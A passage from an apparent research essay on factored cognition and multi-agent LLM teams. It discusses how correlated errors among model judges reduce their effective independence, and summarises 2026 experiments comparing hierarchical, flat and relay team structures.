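**Cost of coordinators.** Good managers are rare and expensive, while a developer can run another copy of a model cheaply. Wentworth doubted that this difference matters much, arguing that if adding coordinators kept helping, companies would already spend much more of their budgets on them. But Radner's estimate of how many employees process information suggests that companies already spend a lot on that work, though not all of those employees are coordinators. Cheap copies also help only if they can coordinate well.

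**Time to learn.** A model starts with general knowledge of more fields than any employee has studied, which favours trees of AI workers over trees of people. But it still has to learn the details of the case, and it also needs time to learn the protocol unless developers train it into the model.

**Amount of context.** At 250 words a minute, a person can read fewer than 4,000 words in 15 minutes. Current language models can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once, though they don't use all of them equally well. One commenter on Wentworth's post, who had designed hardware in teams of about ten, said everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else, because a problem with a laser might be best solved by changing an algorithm. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. A model with a long context could fill the role of one of those ten people.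 Long contexts therefore make AI teams more capable, but they make the teams' successes weaker evidence that a task can be done by workers who each see only a small part of the context.

Workers in a decomposition tree who start each task with no memory of earlier ones lack the knowledge an engineer builds up over several years on a product. This is mostly a disadvantage for trees, although having no memory also gives some protection against the kind of habits that misled Kasper's engineers.

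**Message bandwidth.** A person explaining something aloud gets through perhaps 150 words a minute, while one model can send another the full text of its work almost at once. This favours AI teams if their designers let them share that much. Workers in Ought's tree lose most of the advantage because they receive a short question and return a short answer. Wentworth thought that copies would do better as a society, with small teams, forums and rewards for solving problems, than as a tree.

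### When checkers share their mistakes

A seventh difference counts clearly against trees. The sameness that spares the workers office politics also makes them worse at checking one another. If three checkers each err 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

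Real models fall between these cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 350 models and that, on some benchmarks, they agreed on wrong answers 60 percent of the time.

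Kohli measured how such overlap affects a panel. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions on each of three tasks. In two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations for a short story. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

| Task | Majority of nine, if errors were independent | Majority of nine, actual | Best single model |
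|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 94% | 72% | 72% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 92% | 78% | 84% |
| Explanations | 96% | 89% | 91% |

The first column already allows for some questions being harder than others. In the first set, all nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of these errors are debatable, because a third of the questions were those the 100 people had disagreed on most. Nobody would know in advance which model was best, either. Even so, the panel should have done much better.

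A standard formula turns the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the first set, ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it would stay below 2.6 however many judges were added.

More capable models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on 400 pairs. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, with an error correlation of 0.56. Their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time, while a majority of independent judges with the same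 accuracy would be right about 98 percent of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority was right 68 percent of the time, below the models' average of 71 percent.

Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average correlation between different models in that comparison was 0.24. The errors of identical copies given identical prompts could be even more correlated.

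Using different models helps a little. Strong and weak models shared few errors, and adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority's accuracy rose only from 90 to 91.5 percent, and the three leading models from different companies did better on their own. A tree with several kinds of worker also loses part of the advantage Shah describes, since one protocol may no longer suit every worker.

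Even different types of AI systems may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of this overlap may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters that the models failed to infer.

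These studies all concern judgments for which the models had no conclusive test. A hundred copies that share a blind spot can't get an invalid proof past the proof checker Lean, though they may all fail to find a valid one. For a plan or an explanation, agreement among copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges, as it was for human computers who used the same faulty table.

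### Does a team of models need a manager?

Researchers can now change how a team is organized while keeping its members the same, which is almost impossible with a real company. Their first results on hierarchy contradict each other.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two kinds of team that differed only in the manager's authority. The manager of a hierarchical team could order up to two revisions, while the manager of a flat team could only comment. Both kinds of team had a researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager, with the same models in the same roles, and each wrote one business report about each of 43 laptops.

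A panel of five models rated the flat teams' reports as clearer and more useful, with usefulness scores of 4.72 against 4.62 out of 5. The hierarchical teams used 51.5 percent more tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Their first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports, so the difference arose during revision. A writer told to revise typically kept 88 percent of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". In the 11 runs where the manager never ordered a revision, the hierarchical teams' reports were no worse than the flat teams'.

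The measured gap is only a tenth of a point, and the judges were the same five models that wrote the reports. Two human raters who compared 20 pairs chose the flat report in 21 of 39 decisions, which is close to chance. The increase in hedging is stronger evidence, because Agachan and colleagues counted the hedging words directly.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their hierarchy, three "executives" planned the work, a small group drafted and reviewed an answer, and a last layer settled its final form. In the flat version, seven agents with similar roles discussed the question as equals for up to three rounds. The hierarchy scored higher in seven of nine comparisons, which covered three models and three benchmarks, and used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens. These are the scores for one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B:

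| Benchmark | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue) | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Reasoning about long stories (MuSR) | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |

Part of the large gain in the last row comes from SQuAD questions that have no answer in the text. The right response to these is to say so, which the flat team never did and the hierarchy did 37 percent of the time. If half of the questions were unanswerable, that alone would account for about 18 of the 32 points gained. A single agent clearly instructed to decline such questions might have achieved much of the same improvement.

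Agachan and colleagues suggest that authority helps when a manager can verify the work and does harm when the manager can only offer an opinion. This fits most of the results, including the hierarchy's poor showing on MuSR, where murder mysteries have correct solutions that a manager can't easily check. The flat teams in the two experiments also worked differently. One passed the work along in a fixed order, and the other held a seven-way discussion, which is expensive. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement about cost.

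### Relays, planners and larger teams

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared eight ways of coordinating between 4 and 256 agents, in some 25,000 runs. In a pilot with eight agents, other models graded the solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1:

| Arrangement | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Agents work in a fixed order, read all finished contributions and choose their own roles | 0.72 |
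| One coordinator assigns roles, and the others work at the same time | 0.64 |
| All agents choose at the same time, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.50 |

The fixed order beat the coordinator by 14 percent in a later test with 16 agents and a stronger model. The fixed order resembles Ought's relay, except that each agent had time to read everything its predecessors had produced. That is a plausible reason why it worked, and it means the best arrangement also gave workers the most context.

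In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when it chose its own roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), but the weaker GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Quality did not improve between 64 and 256 agents, but this is weak evidence about scale because Dochkina ran that test on the easiest tasks, where 64 agents already scored 0.96 and had almost no room to improve. The tasks were synthetic, and no people graded the results.

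Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, included a tougher comparison, the best single model working alone. They tested six methods of collaboration on five benchmarks, though not every method on every benchmark. One method, which plans subtasks and then carries them out, is close to a small decomposition tree. On questions that require facts from several documents, it scored 0.54, well above voting (0.33) but about the same as the best single model (0.53). On the other four benchmarks, the best methods only matched the best single model. Each score rests on ten questions, and several scores were already perfect, so the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit.

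Chen and colleagues also varied which agent was formally accountable for the result. This mattered only when the work passed through that agent, because the choice then changed which model did the work. The best choice differed between model families.

The most company-like system had the most impressive result. In *From Skills to Talent*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a company of AI agents that recruits specialists, divides projects into a tree of tasks, reviews the results and revises its procedures after each project. It completed 84.67 percent of a set of software projects, 15.48 percentage points more than the previous best system. But the systems also differed in their agents, tools and procedures, so the gain can't be credited to the tree. The workers were also full coding agents that could hold meetings, rather than copies that each received one small question.

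### What these experiments leave out

The experiments mostly test how to coordinate a few capable workers with ample context. Agachan and colleagues gave every agent access to a shared board with all the work so far, and the agents in Dochkina's best arrangement read every earlier contribution. Most teams had fewer than 20 members. Few tasks involved more material than one agent could read, so dividing them was usually optional.

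None of these comparisons varied how much each worker could see while keeping the model and total computation fixed. A direct test of factored cognition would do that on problems too large for one worker's context, and would leave the workers to work out how to divide the problems themselves. It would also need a single worker with the same total budget for comparison, since a team that uses ten times as many tokens may perform better simply by doing more work.
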